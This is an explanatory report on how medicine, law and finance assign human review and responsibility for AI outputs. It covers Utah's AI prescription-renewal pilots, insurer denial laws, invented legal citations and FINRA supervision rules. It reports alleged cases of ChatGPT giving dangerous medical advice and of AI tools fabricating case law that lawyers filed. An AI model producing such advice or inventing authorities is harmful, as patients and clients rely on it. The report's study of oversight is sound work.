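| Sampled later review | 5 to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |

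Accounts differ on how cases are reviewed in Doctronic's middle phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company samples only 10% of cases in that phase, while the state's documents require clinicians to review the prescriptions soon after they are sent.

If physicians found no serious errors in 250 prescriptions, that would be only modest evidence of safety, because the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. For Nolla's 100 patients, the corresponding figure is 3.6%, which is easier to accept because the worst likely outcome is irritated skin, but the same rate of serious errors with blood thinners would be intolerable.

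In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The board had learned of the pilot only after it launched. It argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose and look for side effects, and that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians also objected to renewals that no physician reviews and takes responsibility for at the time.

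The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That answers the board's complaint about the first phase but not about the later phases, which worried the board most.

The dispute is partly about what the software would replace. The board described a physician who reassesses the patient at each refill. Doctronic claims, in its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is the usual practice, a program that asks every patient about side effects could be safer, even if it occasionally makes mistakes. The pilot can't show whether the software is safer, because it doesn't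 compare it with ordinary renewals.

By August 2026, seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. The first physician wanted more information on 9% of the renewals the software recommended, and a second physician reviewed those. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals, which means the second physician approved about two-thirds of the ones they reviewed.

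The 97% approval rate overstates the software's performance. A second physician reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, so the second review could only raise the rate. The second physician might have objected to some of the other 91% if she had reviewed them too. The reviewers also work for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

Physicians considered 31% of the software's escalations overcautious, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. Each adjustment weakens the record built up so far, because the physicians were checking an earlier version. This problem doesn't arise with a resident who has done 50 spinal taps, because the same person will do the next one. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget describes, uses the term "scope creep" for the wider problem that once a hospital or state has accepted a system, the vendor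 may change it with much less scrutiny than at the start.

Utah has since tightened its terms. It dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, and a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. August AI, which also renews prescriptions, needs written approval before it can reduce human oversight. According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, August AI's list of about 148 drugs begins with the lower-risk ones. Outside evaluators will assess the results.

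However, a state can only waive its own rules. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Other states have tightened their rules instead. A Maine law of April 2026 bars mental health professionals from using AI for treatment decisions, according to Holland & Knight.

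### Should software hold a licence?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, rejects the idea that AI is a trainee who eventually qualifies. At its annual meeting in June 2026, it adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool under physicians' oversight, both in patient care and in insurers' decisions, according to its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. In November it took up licensing, and it announced the new policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

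Some advocates want states to recognise AI as a healthcare provider. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a group of state legislators and businesses, would create a new provider category for it. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) explicitly follows the path of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who began under supervision and later gained independence. The Cicero bill would also require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do, to stop doctors from protecting their own trade.

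That suspicion has some basis, since the AMA has long opposed independent practice for nurse practitioners, and its members would lose work to software. But trials of nurse practitioners provide little evidence about software. Nurse practitioners pass exams and make mistakes one patient at a time, while a fault in a widely used program affects every patient with the same problem at once.

Bressman (2026) takes a middle position in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, criticising the state's sandbox and, as TechTarget reports, seeing a need for a licensing framework designed for AI. Such a licence could expire when the vendor changes the model, which would address much of Mello's concern. It wouldn't by itself determine who pays when a patient is hurt.

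### Laws on denials of coverage

Health insurers also review care to decide whether to pay for it. A growing number of states require a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse payment on the grounds that a treatment is medically unnecessary.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional must decide, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history. Texas bars automated systems from making such refusals, wholly or partly. Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment. Medicare Advantage, the private version of federal insurance for older people, requires a physician or other suitable professional with relevant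 expertise to review a denial before the insurer issues it.

U.S. House members have proposed a similar ban on denials by AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

These laws mostly let software handle approvals, much like Anthropic's exemption for favourable decisions. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the decisions that hurt patients, provided they actually review them.

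### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, examined PXDX, a system used by Cigna, one of America's largest health insurers. It compared the test or treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and sent mismatches to a company doctor for denial. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign off 50, without opening a patient's file.

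The whole batch would have taken the doctors around 100 hours. Giving each claim one minute would have taken 5,000.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX is simple sorting software that it had used for over a decade, mainly to pay doctors faster for common and fairly cheap procedures. It also stressed that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it.

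This reply is partly reasonable, since a billing dispute over a cheap test is low in severity and a full review of every mismatch might cost more than it saved. But in that case the insurer could tell patients that software had rejected the claim and offer them an easy appeal. A doctor's signature suggests that someone with medical training has considered the case, which may discourage a patient from challenging the denial. Patients also lose money. One patient, a physician, was billed $350 for a vitamin D test and spent months appealing before an outside reviewer ruled that Cigna should pay.

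Naming a reviewer is therefore not enough. Cigna's doctors had the licence and the authority to reverse a denial, but they didn't look at the information that might have given them a reason to. Their chance of correcting an error was close to zero, so under the rule for when a review is worthwhile, the benefit of their review was also close to zero.

Utah is drafting a stricter test for clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the text that the state posted in November 2026 for next year's legislative session. A licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes:

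- checking a sample of the outputs
- checking after the patient has received the output
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- review by a clinician with too many outputs, or too little time or information

If the test applied to insurers, the 1.2-second denials would fail at least the last part of it. A pharmacist's approval of the apixaban reply would also fail if she couldn't see the current prescription. The later phases of Utah's own pilots don't meet the definition either. The draft would treat such systems as autonomous and allow them only under a special agreement with the state.

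### Who answers for a missed error

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), it says that physicians who use AI remain responsible for the care they give. They must be able to explain why they followed a recommendation, and they can't defend a decision just by saying the software recommended it. Patients therefore have one identifiable person to hold to account, and that person has a strong reason to read the AI's output carefully. Some states have written similar duties into law. Texas, for example, requires practitioners to review all the records they create with AI, according to the American Medical Association.

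*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how such an arrangement can go wrong. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can protect the system and its makers by absorbing the blame, despite having had little control over what the machine did. She draws on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the automation that had confused them.

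Reviewers of AI answers fit this description well. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, calls clinicians the "final filter" for AI output and warns that they often have little insight into how the system reached its conclusion. In the simulation of patient messages, physicians let through two-thirds of the faulty drafts. A clinic that knows this and still makes its reviewer solely responsible is using the reviewer to take the blame for errors.

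But some missed errors are the reviewer's fault. If the correct apixaban dose was on the pharmacist's screen and she didn't look, she should answer for the error. If the dose was only in another department's notes, which her software didn't show, the clinic that set up the screen had far more power than she did to prevent the mistake.

Under Utah's draft, a clinician who acts on a wrong AI output would be presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient's lawyer could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have noticed the error. The presumption wouldn't protect the hospital or the developer. For systems that act before a clinician's review, anyone who controls the system, including the developer, could be sued for malpractice like any other provider, and the patient could recover the full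 amount from any one of them.

A jury would still have to decide what was reasonably detectable, and Nonalgorithmic describes research on how people judge this. In one study, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI system had flagged the bleed, 73% did, but this fell to 49% when they learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms. In another study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and 53% sided against one who had also read it beforehand. Participants in both studies judged short written cases and did not hear witnesses as a jury would.

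The results matter for clinics that show reviewers a sensitivity score. A high score on a reply the pharmacist approved could become evidence against her. Telling the jury the score's precision could help her. Having her judge the case before she sees the AI's result might protect both her and the patient.

Doctronic's agreement with Utah shields some clinicians more directly. The state's licensing division won't discipline a provider whose only part in a renewal is to be its "named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to someone who never saw the case, but it means the prescription carries the name of someone who didn't judge whether it was appropriate. Patients can still sue, although Mello finds the contract unclear about how far Doctronic would be accountable. FOX 13 reports that August AI's agreement has clearer liability terms.

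The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market from December 2026. It lets injured people claim against the maker of a defective product without proving negligence. They still have to prove that the product was defective, which is hard when the same model gives good advice to most people.

If no clinician saw the advice, patients can only turn to the company. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports two lawsuits against OpenAI. In July 2026 a Florida man alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. In October the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT gave her dangerous advice and that she died after tapering off her medication. A court would have to decide whether the advice was wrong and whether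 it caused the harm.

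## How law assigns supervision and responsibility

Law firms often send clients work drafted by a junior lawyer or a paralegal, who has legal training but no licence. American lawyers' ethics rules set out who must supervise such work and when the supervisor is responsible for someone else's mistake. The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for lawyers, writes these rules as Model Rules, and nearly every state has adopted a version.

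### What a supervisor owes

Rule 5.1 covers supervision of other lawyers. In North Dakota Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers, and Supervisory Lawyers* (2006), which is close to the ABA's text, it has three parts:

- Partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure the firm has measures that give reasonable assurance its lawyers follow the rules.
- A direct supervisor must make reasonable efforts to ensure the lawyer she supervises follows them.
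- A lawyer is responsible for someone else's breach if she ordered it or knowingly approved it. A manager or direct supervisor is also responsible if she learned of it in time to avoid or reduce the damage and didn't take reasonable action.

North Dakota Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants* (2016) sets much the same duties for the work of people who aren't lawyers. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the title of its version, to make clear that the rule also covers outside services. Lawyers now apply it to AI tools as well.

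Suppose an associate asks a model whether a client can break her lease, then emails the client the answer without reading the lease. If the firm has sensible checks and the associate skipped them, the partner in charge may have broken no rule. If the firm has no checks, the partner has broken Rule 5.1, even if she never saw the email. If she reads the email the next morning, realises the advice is wrong and does nothing, she is also responsible for the associate's breach.

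These rules concern professional discipline. The comments on *Rule 5.1* in the Ohio Rules of Professional Conduct leave open whether the client can sue the supervisor. They also say that a supervisor's duties don't reduce each lawyer's own duties. A firm is generally liable for its employees' negligence, however well it supervised them, so the client may be able to recover her losses even if no partner did anything wrong.

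### How much checking an AI draft needs

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies the existing rules to generative AI. It is advisory, but courts cite it. Managers must set clear policies on how the firm may use AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff meet their professional duties when they use it. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, notes that the opinion doesn't set a fixed amount of checking. The amount depends on the tool and the task.

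A lawyer who asks a model for ideas doesn't need to check much, because she will judge the ideas herself. She can use it to summarize several hundred contracts without reading them all if she has tested it on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. For a court filing, she must check the citations and the analysis.

This approach is more flexible than the AI companies' lists of high-risk areas because it accounts for how often a tool is wrong as well as the answer's subject. But a small test is weak evidence, and the next batch of contracts may be harder.

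The opinion also suggests that tools designed for legal work may need less checking. But research cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The researchers tested these tools in 2024, and newer ones are probably better, but designing a tool for lawyers doesn't by itself make its answers reliable enough to go unchecked.

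Courts have since been more specific about filings. Illinois's Supreme Court has allowed AI since January 2025 but holds lawyers accountable for the accuracy of what they submit. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). According to *A.I. FLAMEOUT Lawyers Clipped for Hallucination Intoxication*, a law firm's blog post, the court considers it inadequate for a lawyer to ask an AI and confirm only that the cited case exists, because the lawyer must also read the case and reason about it.

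### Utah's risk grades for legal services

Utah has tried a more explicit system. Its Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services in August 2020, years before the state let software renew prescriptions. Approved companies are exempt from rules that stop people who aren't lawyers from owning law firms or giving legal advice.

The office that runs the sandbox grades each service by the risk of three harms to consumers. A client might get a poor legal result, fail to use a legal right through ignorance or bad advice, or buy a service she doesn't need. In simplified form, the grades work like this:

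| Risk | Typical service | Lawyer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Advice from a law firm that outside investors partly own | A lawyer gives the advice |
| Moderate | Legal help from software or a trained person without a licence | A lawyer is involved |
| High | The same kinds of help | No lawyer is involved |

Services graded as riskier must report data more often, and lawyers audit a sample of their work. The grade depends mainly on who provides the help, whereas a sensitivity score usually depends on what the answer says. The grade also already accounts for supervision, so the same program can drop from high to moderate risk when a lawyer joins, even though its drafts are as likely to be wrong as before. A clinic therefore can't use this kind of grade to decide which answers need a reviewer.

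The office has reported roughly one harm-related complaint for every several thousand services. That rate is reassuring about obvious failures, but people can complain only about harm they notice. The second harm on the office's list, failing to use a right, is especially hard to notice because a client who doesn't know she has the right won't know she failed to use it.

Complaints are too rare for these figures to show that the grades predicted harm. At one complaint per 5,000 services, a grade with 20,000 services would produce about four complaints. A grade with the same number of services and twice the risk would produce about eight, and chance could easily explain that difference. The higher grades also came with closer monitoring, which could hide a real difference in risk. More data may come slowly, because the court later narrowed eligibility and the number of participants fell from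 several dozen to around a dozen.

The audits could provide a better test if lawyers read random samples from every grade without knowing the grades.

### Who answers for invented citations

When lawyers file AI drafts without checking them, the most conspicuous result is a citation to a case that doesn't exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by Charlotin, collects court decisions from around the world in which someone relied on content that AI had made up. It had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

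New entries fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall to better AI tools, though he is still adding decisions, so the latest figures may rise. In Canada, however, Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports an increase, from 104 such decisions in 2025 to 146 in the first nine months of 2026.

The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished, though it is often mistaken for a count of punished lawyers. Vaquill analysed the list in October and found 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves, with no lawyer to supervise the work. Another 587 involved lawyers, and the list records a professional sanction in 116 of those. Where a lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000.

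*Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025), from the Circuit Court of Cook County, contains one of the clearest accounts of how a review fails. A jury had awarded $24 million to the families of two children poisoned by lead paint. The housing authority's lawyers asked the court to reconsider and supported a central argument with a case that ChatGPT had invented.

At least three experienced lawyers worked on the document, but it was still filed with the invented case in it. The partner who drafted the passage citing it didn't check the citation, and expected other partners to review her work. The lead partner, whose signature was on the filing, gave it a "final look-through" for typing errors and facts from the trial. He left the legal points to a colleague who specialised in appeals, and said nobody expected him to check the citations, of which there were more than 58.

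The families asked for sanctions against the drafter, the signer, two supervising lawyers, the firm and the housing authority, according to HeplerBroom's *An Illinois Court Responds to Hallucinated Cases*. ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* reports that the judge ordered the signer to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500, but didn't sanction the drafter. The drafter had argued that the Illinois rule doesn't apply to lawyers who didn't sign the filing. She had already lost her job, and another judge had fined her $10 for a similar filing.

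The person who introduced the error paid nothing in this case, which seems odd, but the signer had the last chance to stop it, and the firm had set up a process in which everyone could assume that someone else was checking. The judge criticized the lawyers most for what they did after the error was discovered. The signer insisted that only one citation was wrong, while the families' lawyers found 14 places where the filing misdescribed real cases.

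A court can also sanction a supervisor who didn't sign the filing. In the Northern District of California's *Hill v. Workday* (2026), one lawyer signed a brief containing an invented case, and another was listed below as counsel. The judge sanctioned the signer first, and later sanctioned the second lawyer for failing to supervise her. He wrote that a supervising lawyer should, at minimum, read every pleading and check its citations, which is far stricter than "reasonable efforts". But the second lawyer had also missed a hearing and ignored a court order, so the decision is weaker evidence of how a court would treat a supervisor who cooperated.

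In *LNU v. Blanche*, two immigration lawyers admitted that they hadn't vetted citations from brief writers who weren't licensed lawyers, as Varona (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*. The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they corrected the brief, according to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. Because the size of a penalty depends partly on honesty, it is a poor measure of how much harm the error did.

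When a lawyer files invented citations, the client sometimes suffers most. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer kept filing them despite warnings. The judge entered judgment without a trial against the client, who had chosen the lawyer but had probably never seen the citations. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

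### What a signature proves

In American federal courts, Rule 11 makes a lawyer's signature a promise that she has read the document and made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Because the lawyer has already accepted responsibility by signing, the court doesn't have to work out who typed which sentence or which tool they used.

A signature doesn't show that the signer did the promised review. In the Chicago case, colleagues sent finished documents to the lead partner's assistant, who filed them with a template that already contained the partner's electronic signature. The signature would have looked the same if he had read every case. Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, and their signatures didn't show whether they had reviewed each one either.

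A written policy doesn't prove much either. The signer told the judge that his firm prohibited AI, but five days before the filing, the firm had replaced a ban on unapproved use with a duty to review AI output "meticulously".

Some courts also require lawyers to document how they used or checked AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) quotes a rule under which a lawyer who files AI-assisted work must certify whether it was personally reviewed and describe in detail how the authorities and facts were verified. The judge in *Hill v. Workday* requires lawyers to keep records, such as their prompts, that show they complied with his rules on AI. A description of the steps is still the lawyer's own account, but a false description is easier to disprove than a signature.

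Rules that only require lawyers to label AI-assisted work are less promising. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the legal journalist Joe Patrice predicts that such labels will soon be useless because AI is becoming part of almost all the software lawyers use. If every filing has the label, judges can't use it to decide which filings to check.

A second AI check isn't a safe substitute for a lawyer reading the brief. The lawyer in the New York trademark case ran his brief through three rounds of AI review, and 14 of the 60 cases it cited still didn't exist. It also matters that the lawyer reads the brief after the last edit. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the new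 version without reading it. It contained seven false or misrepresented quotations. A firm's software could prevent this by cancelling an approval whenever the text changes.

### Why courts catch fake cases and miss bad advice

An invented case is unusually easy to catch because anyone with a legal database can look it up, and the other side has a strong reason to do so. A judge who finds one will often write about it in a public order. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that hurt the client in ways that are hard to notice.

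Arguments that hurt a client are much harder to find. Suppose a model wrongly tells a tenant that she has no claim against her landlord, a busy lawyer approves the letter, and the tenant drops the matter. Without a lawsuit, no opponent or judge ever reads the advice. A mistake in a will can go unnoticed for 30 years, and by then the client has died and can't explain what she wanted.

Even in court, opposing lawyers may not reliably catch AI errors. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes a fee dispute in Mississippi in which both sides filed citations that AI had invented. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case.

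Invented citations are also an unreliable sign of harm. Charlotin told AFP (in a report carried by The Straits Times) that some lawyers who submit them still win because they were right on the merits. The Louisiana judge granted part of the motion despite its false quotations.

Charlotin's list can't show whether a sensitivity score for legal answers tracks harm, because it contains only the errors that courts noticed and discussed. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound or how many wrong ones passed unnoticed. To check its own advice, a firm would have to sample letters it has already sent, much as lawyers in a large lawsuit sample the documents they have set aside as irrelevant.

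Software can already check whether a cited case exists, and firms should use it. But if invented cases disappear, judges and clients will lose the most obvious sign that nobody read the draft.

### England lets anyone give legal advice

In England and Wales, the law reserves only a few activities for authorised people, such as conducting litigation and speaking in court. With some exceptions, including immigration, anyone can give legal advice for money. A company could therefore, without involving a lawyer, sell a chatbot that tells tenants their rights. In many American states, this might count as unlicensed practice. The company's customers would have less protection than a law firm's clients, because they generally couldn't complain to the Legal Ombudsman.

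The rules are tighter for law firms. The Solicitors Regulation Authority licenses firms as well as individual solicitors, so it can examine a firm's checks before any client uses the firm. In May 2025 it approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. The regulator said that the system cannot propose case law, because the risk of invented cases is serious, and that named solicitors remain accountable for its work. By blocking that one kind of answer, the firm removed the risk without needing a reviewer.

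In 2025, England's High Court heard two cases together that involved invented citations, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. It told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical and effective steps to prevent such citations, which resembles the managers' duty in Rule 5.1. It also warned that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had done so. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) has since counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom. That is far fewer than in the United States, but the difference doesn't show which approach works better without the number of AI-assisted filings in each country.

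In *Al-Haroun*, the client had done the legal research himself with AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Although the client apologised and accepted responsibility, the court referred the solicitor to his regulator.

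## How finance assigns supervision and responsibility

American brokers already sort messages for review much as a routing rule would sort AI answers. The rules come from their self-regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Whether a supervisor must approve a message before it goes out depends mainly on how many people will receive it and whether it promotes an investment.

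### Two messages about a bond fund

The main rule, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, defines a retail communication as a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A message that reaches 25 or fewer is correspondence. A third category covers messages that go only to institutions.

A registered principal, who is a licensed supervisor, must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. The main exceptions are posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. Firms supervise those, like correspondence, under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*. That rule requires firms to review correspondence for complaints, instructions and anything involving clients' money or securities. Each firm decides, based on risk, how much else to review and whether to review messages before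 or after they are sent. A firm that doesn't review everything before it is sent must train its staff and check that they follow its procedures.

Suppose a broker's language model drafts a message telling 400 clients to move spare cash into the firm's long-term bond fund, described as having "no risk". Because the message recommends a product to more than 25 people, a principal must approve it before it goes out. She should strike out "no risk", because the rule forbids misleading claims and bond prices fall when interest rates rise. The firm keeps a copy with her name and the date of her approval. Since the message promotes a mutual fund, the firm must also file it with FINRA within ten business days of first use.

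The same week, a client writes that she has $60,000 set aside to buy a flat next spring and asks whether the fund is a good place for it. The model drafts a reply: "Yes, your money will be safe there." Because the reply is correspondence, it can go out at once unless the firm's own procedures require it to be held. A principal may see it in next month's sample, or never. Many firms pick emails for review by searching for words such as "guarantee", none of which appear in this reply.

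The ban on misleading claims still applies to the reply, and a separate SEC rule requires brokers who recommend an investment to act in the client's best interest. But the principal who stopped the false claim in the first message may never see it repeated in the reply.

The harm depends on how likely readers are to act and how much they would lose, as well as on how many there are. If 2% of the 400 clients follow the first message and lose $1,000 each, the total loss is $8,000. The client with the $60,000 is much more likely to act on a personal answer. If the chance is 50% and she would lose $5,000, her expected loss is $2,500. Four such replies would have a total expected loss of $10,000, more than the loss from the mass message, and a model that is wrong about the fund will probably mislead everyone who asks about it.

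AI also makes it harder to count how many people received a communication. A firm that sends the same text to 30 clients has clearly sent a retail communication, but a model might give 30 clients the same advice in 30 different wordings. FINRA has said that a chatbot's messages can fall into any of the three categories, depending on their nature.

### FINRA's proposal to let firms choose

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) proposed dropping the requirement that a principal approve every retail communication in advance. Each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which kinds need prior approval. FINRA took comments until 11 September, and any final version would need to go to the SEC. The proposal lists eight factors for firms to consider, and the right-hand column below suggests what each could show about an AI answer.

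| FINRA's factor | What it could reveal about an AI answer |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the product, and the firm's familiarity with it | Error probability |
| Qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message | Error probability, which the firm would have to estimate by testing the model |
| Whether the message recommends or promotes something | How likely the reader is to act |
| Whether the product comes from an affiliate or another company | A motive to oversell |
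| Whether the message seems tailored to a person or group | How far the reader will rely on it |
| Performance figures, rankings or comparisons | Error probability |
| Medium and method of distribution | How many people an error reaches |
| Past problems with the firm's or its staff's messages | Error probability |

FINRA's factors are close to a specification for a sensitivity score. They are broader than the AI companies' lists of subjects because they include evidence about past errors. FINRA doesn't weight the factors, so two firms could score the same message very differently.

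The notice also includes data for testing a crude version of such a score. FINRA reviewed about 177,000 retail communications that firms had to file between 2023 and 2025.

| Filings | Number | Share that broke FINRA's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use, from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Before first use, funds' own performance rankings and comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |
| All filings before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
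| All filings after first use | 172,898 | 10% |

A rule that held only the new firms' filings would have 69% precision but only about 5% recall, because the far larger group of later filings contained about 17,000 of the roughly 18,000 faulty messages. The comparison isn't quite fair to new firms, because they must file everything they publish widely, while established firms mostly file messages about particular products. FINRA also counts technical breaches, so the figures don't measure harm to investors.

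FINRA wants to let firms publish fund rankings before filing them. It argues that the risk is small because the rankings have a 13% failure rate, compared with 24% for all filings made before first use. But new firms raise that 24% average. Fund messages in general are a better comparison, and about 10% of those broke the rules.

A principal, who is a licensed supervisor, has to approve a message before the firm files it. Unless firms ignored that duty too, principals had already approved nearly all of the 18,000 faulty messages, which shows that required approval by a licensed person leaves many errors in place. Their correction rate is unknown because nobody recorded how many faults they removed before approving the messages.

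### Who the principal is

To supervise a brokerage firm's general business, a person normally needs a licence to sell securities and must then pass the Series 24, a 150-question exam on supervision and the rules. Because passing the exam doesn't make someone an expert on every product, the firm must also make reasonable efforts to establish that its supervisors are qualified, by experience or training, for the work it assigns them.

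According to FINRA's *Supervision*, a firm's written procedures should identify the individuals responsible for each review. The firm must keep a record of all its supervisors' names and the dates they served for at least three years. Supervisors may not supervise their own work, or anyone who decides their pay or whether they keep their job, though FINRA makes exceptions for very small firms and the most senior executives. A clinic could usefully copy this last rule, because a pharmacist will find it harder to keep rejecting drafts if the manager who bought the software also writes her annual review.

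For correspondence, the record must show who reviewed which message and when, and what the firm did about any significant problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review", so the kind of approval Cigna's doctors gave would not count. The principal can delegate some of the reading to unlicensed staff but remains responsible for it.

FINRA records that two commenters opposed allowing risk-based review of transactions and correspondence because they expected it to reduce supervision.

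### What happens when supervision fails

The firm has final responsibility, but under federal securities law the SEC can also fine or suspend a supervisor personally for failing to reasonably supervise an employee who broke the law. The supervisor has a defence if the firm had procedures that should have prevented and detected the violation, and if she did her part under them and had no reason to think others weren't following them. As under the lawyers' Rule 5.1, missing one error doesn't make her liable.

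Between 2020 and 2023, the online broker M1 Finance paid about 1,700 social media influencers to promote it, and no principal approved their posts in advance. One influencer claimed that customers who borrowed against their investments could repay whenever they liked, although a broker can demand its money back at any time. The influencers brought in more than 39,400 new accounts. In 2024, FINRA fined the firm $850,000, or about $22 for each new account. A fast-growing company could treat that as an advertising expense, so the fine alone gives it little reason to pay for careful review.

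The penalties for individuals were harsher in the Salomon Brothers case. In April 1991, the investment bank's senior executives learned that Paul Mozer, its head of government bond trading, had submitted a false bid in an auction of US Treasury securities. They agreed that the bank should report it, but it didn't do so until August. In the meantime, nobody investigated Mozer or restricted his trading. The SEC found that each executive had left this to someone else. The chairman, John Gutfreund, paid $100,000 and agreed never to run a securities firm again. The president paid $75,000 and received a six-month suspension, and the vice-chairman paid $50,000 and received a three-month suspension.

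The Chicago lawyers who cited an invented case in a filing each expected a colleague to check it. FINRA's requirement that firms name the person responsible for each review addresses this problem, but it works less well when messages arrive faster than that person can read them.

In its July notice, FINRA accepts that generative AI can be part of a firm's system for supervising messages if the firm vets, tests and monitors it. People would then supervise the reviewing software instead of checking each message, so a firm that writes procedures for AI-generated messages could consider whether those people are qualified to do so.

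### Treating the score as a model

In 2011, the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, a letter giving banks guidance on the risk of relying on a faulty model, such as one that estimates whether borrowers will repay. In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if weak control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

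A bank that follows the guidance first judges how material each model is, based on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business its output affects. The bank then tests the more material models more rigorously, normally before first using them, and afterwards compares their output with actual outcomes.

SR 11-7 generally called for validators who had neither built nor used the model. The new text still calls for "effective challenge" from experts who are independent enough to stay objective and influential enough to get changes made. But it treats the rigour of their review as more important than the structure of the organisation, which gives a bank more room to let close colleagues check each other's models.

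Whether a sensitivity score falls under the guidance depends on how it works.

| Kind of score | Status under the April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Fixed points for words such as "guarantee" | Outside, as a rule-based process with no statistical theory behind it |
| Classifier trained on past answers and their errors | Inside, if it is complex enough to count as a model |
| Language model that grades each answer | Outside, as generative AI |

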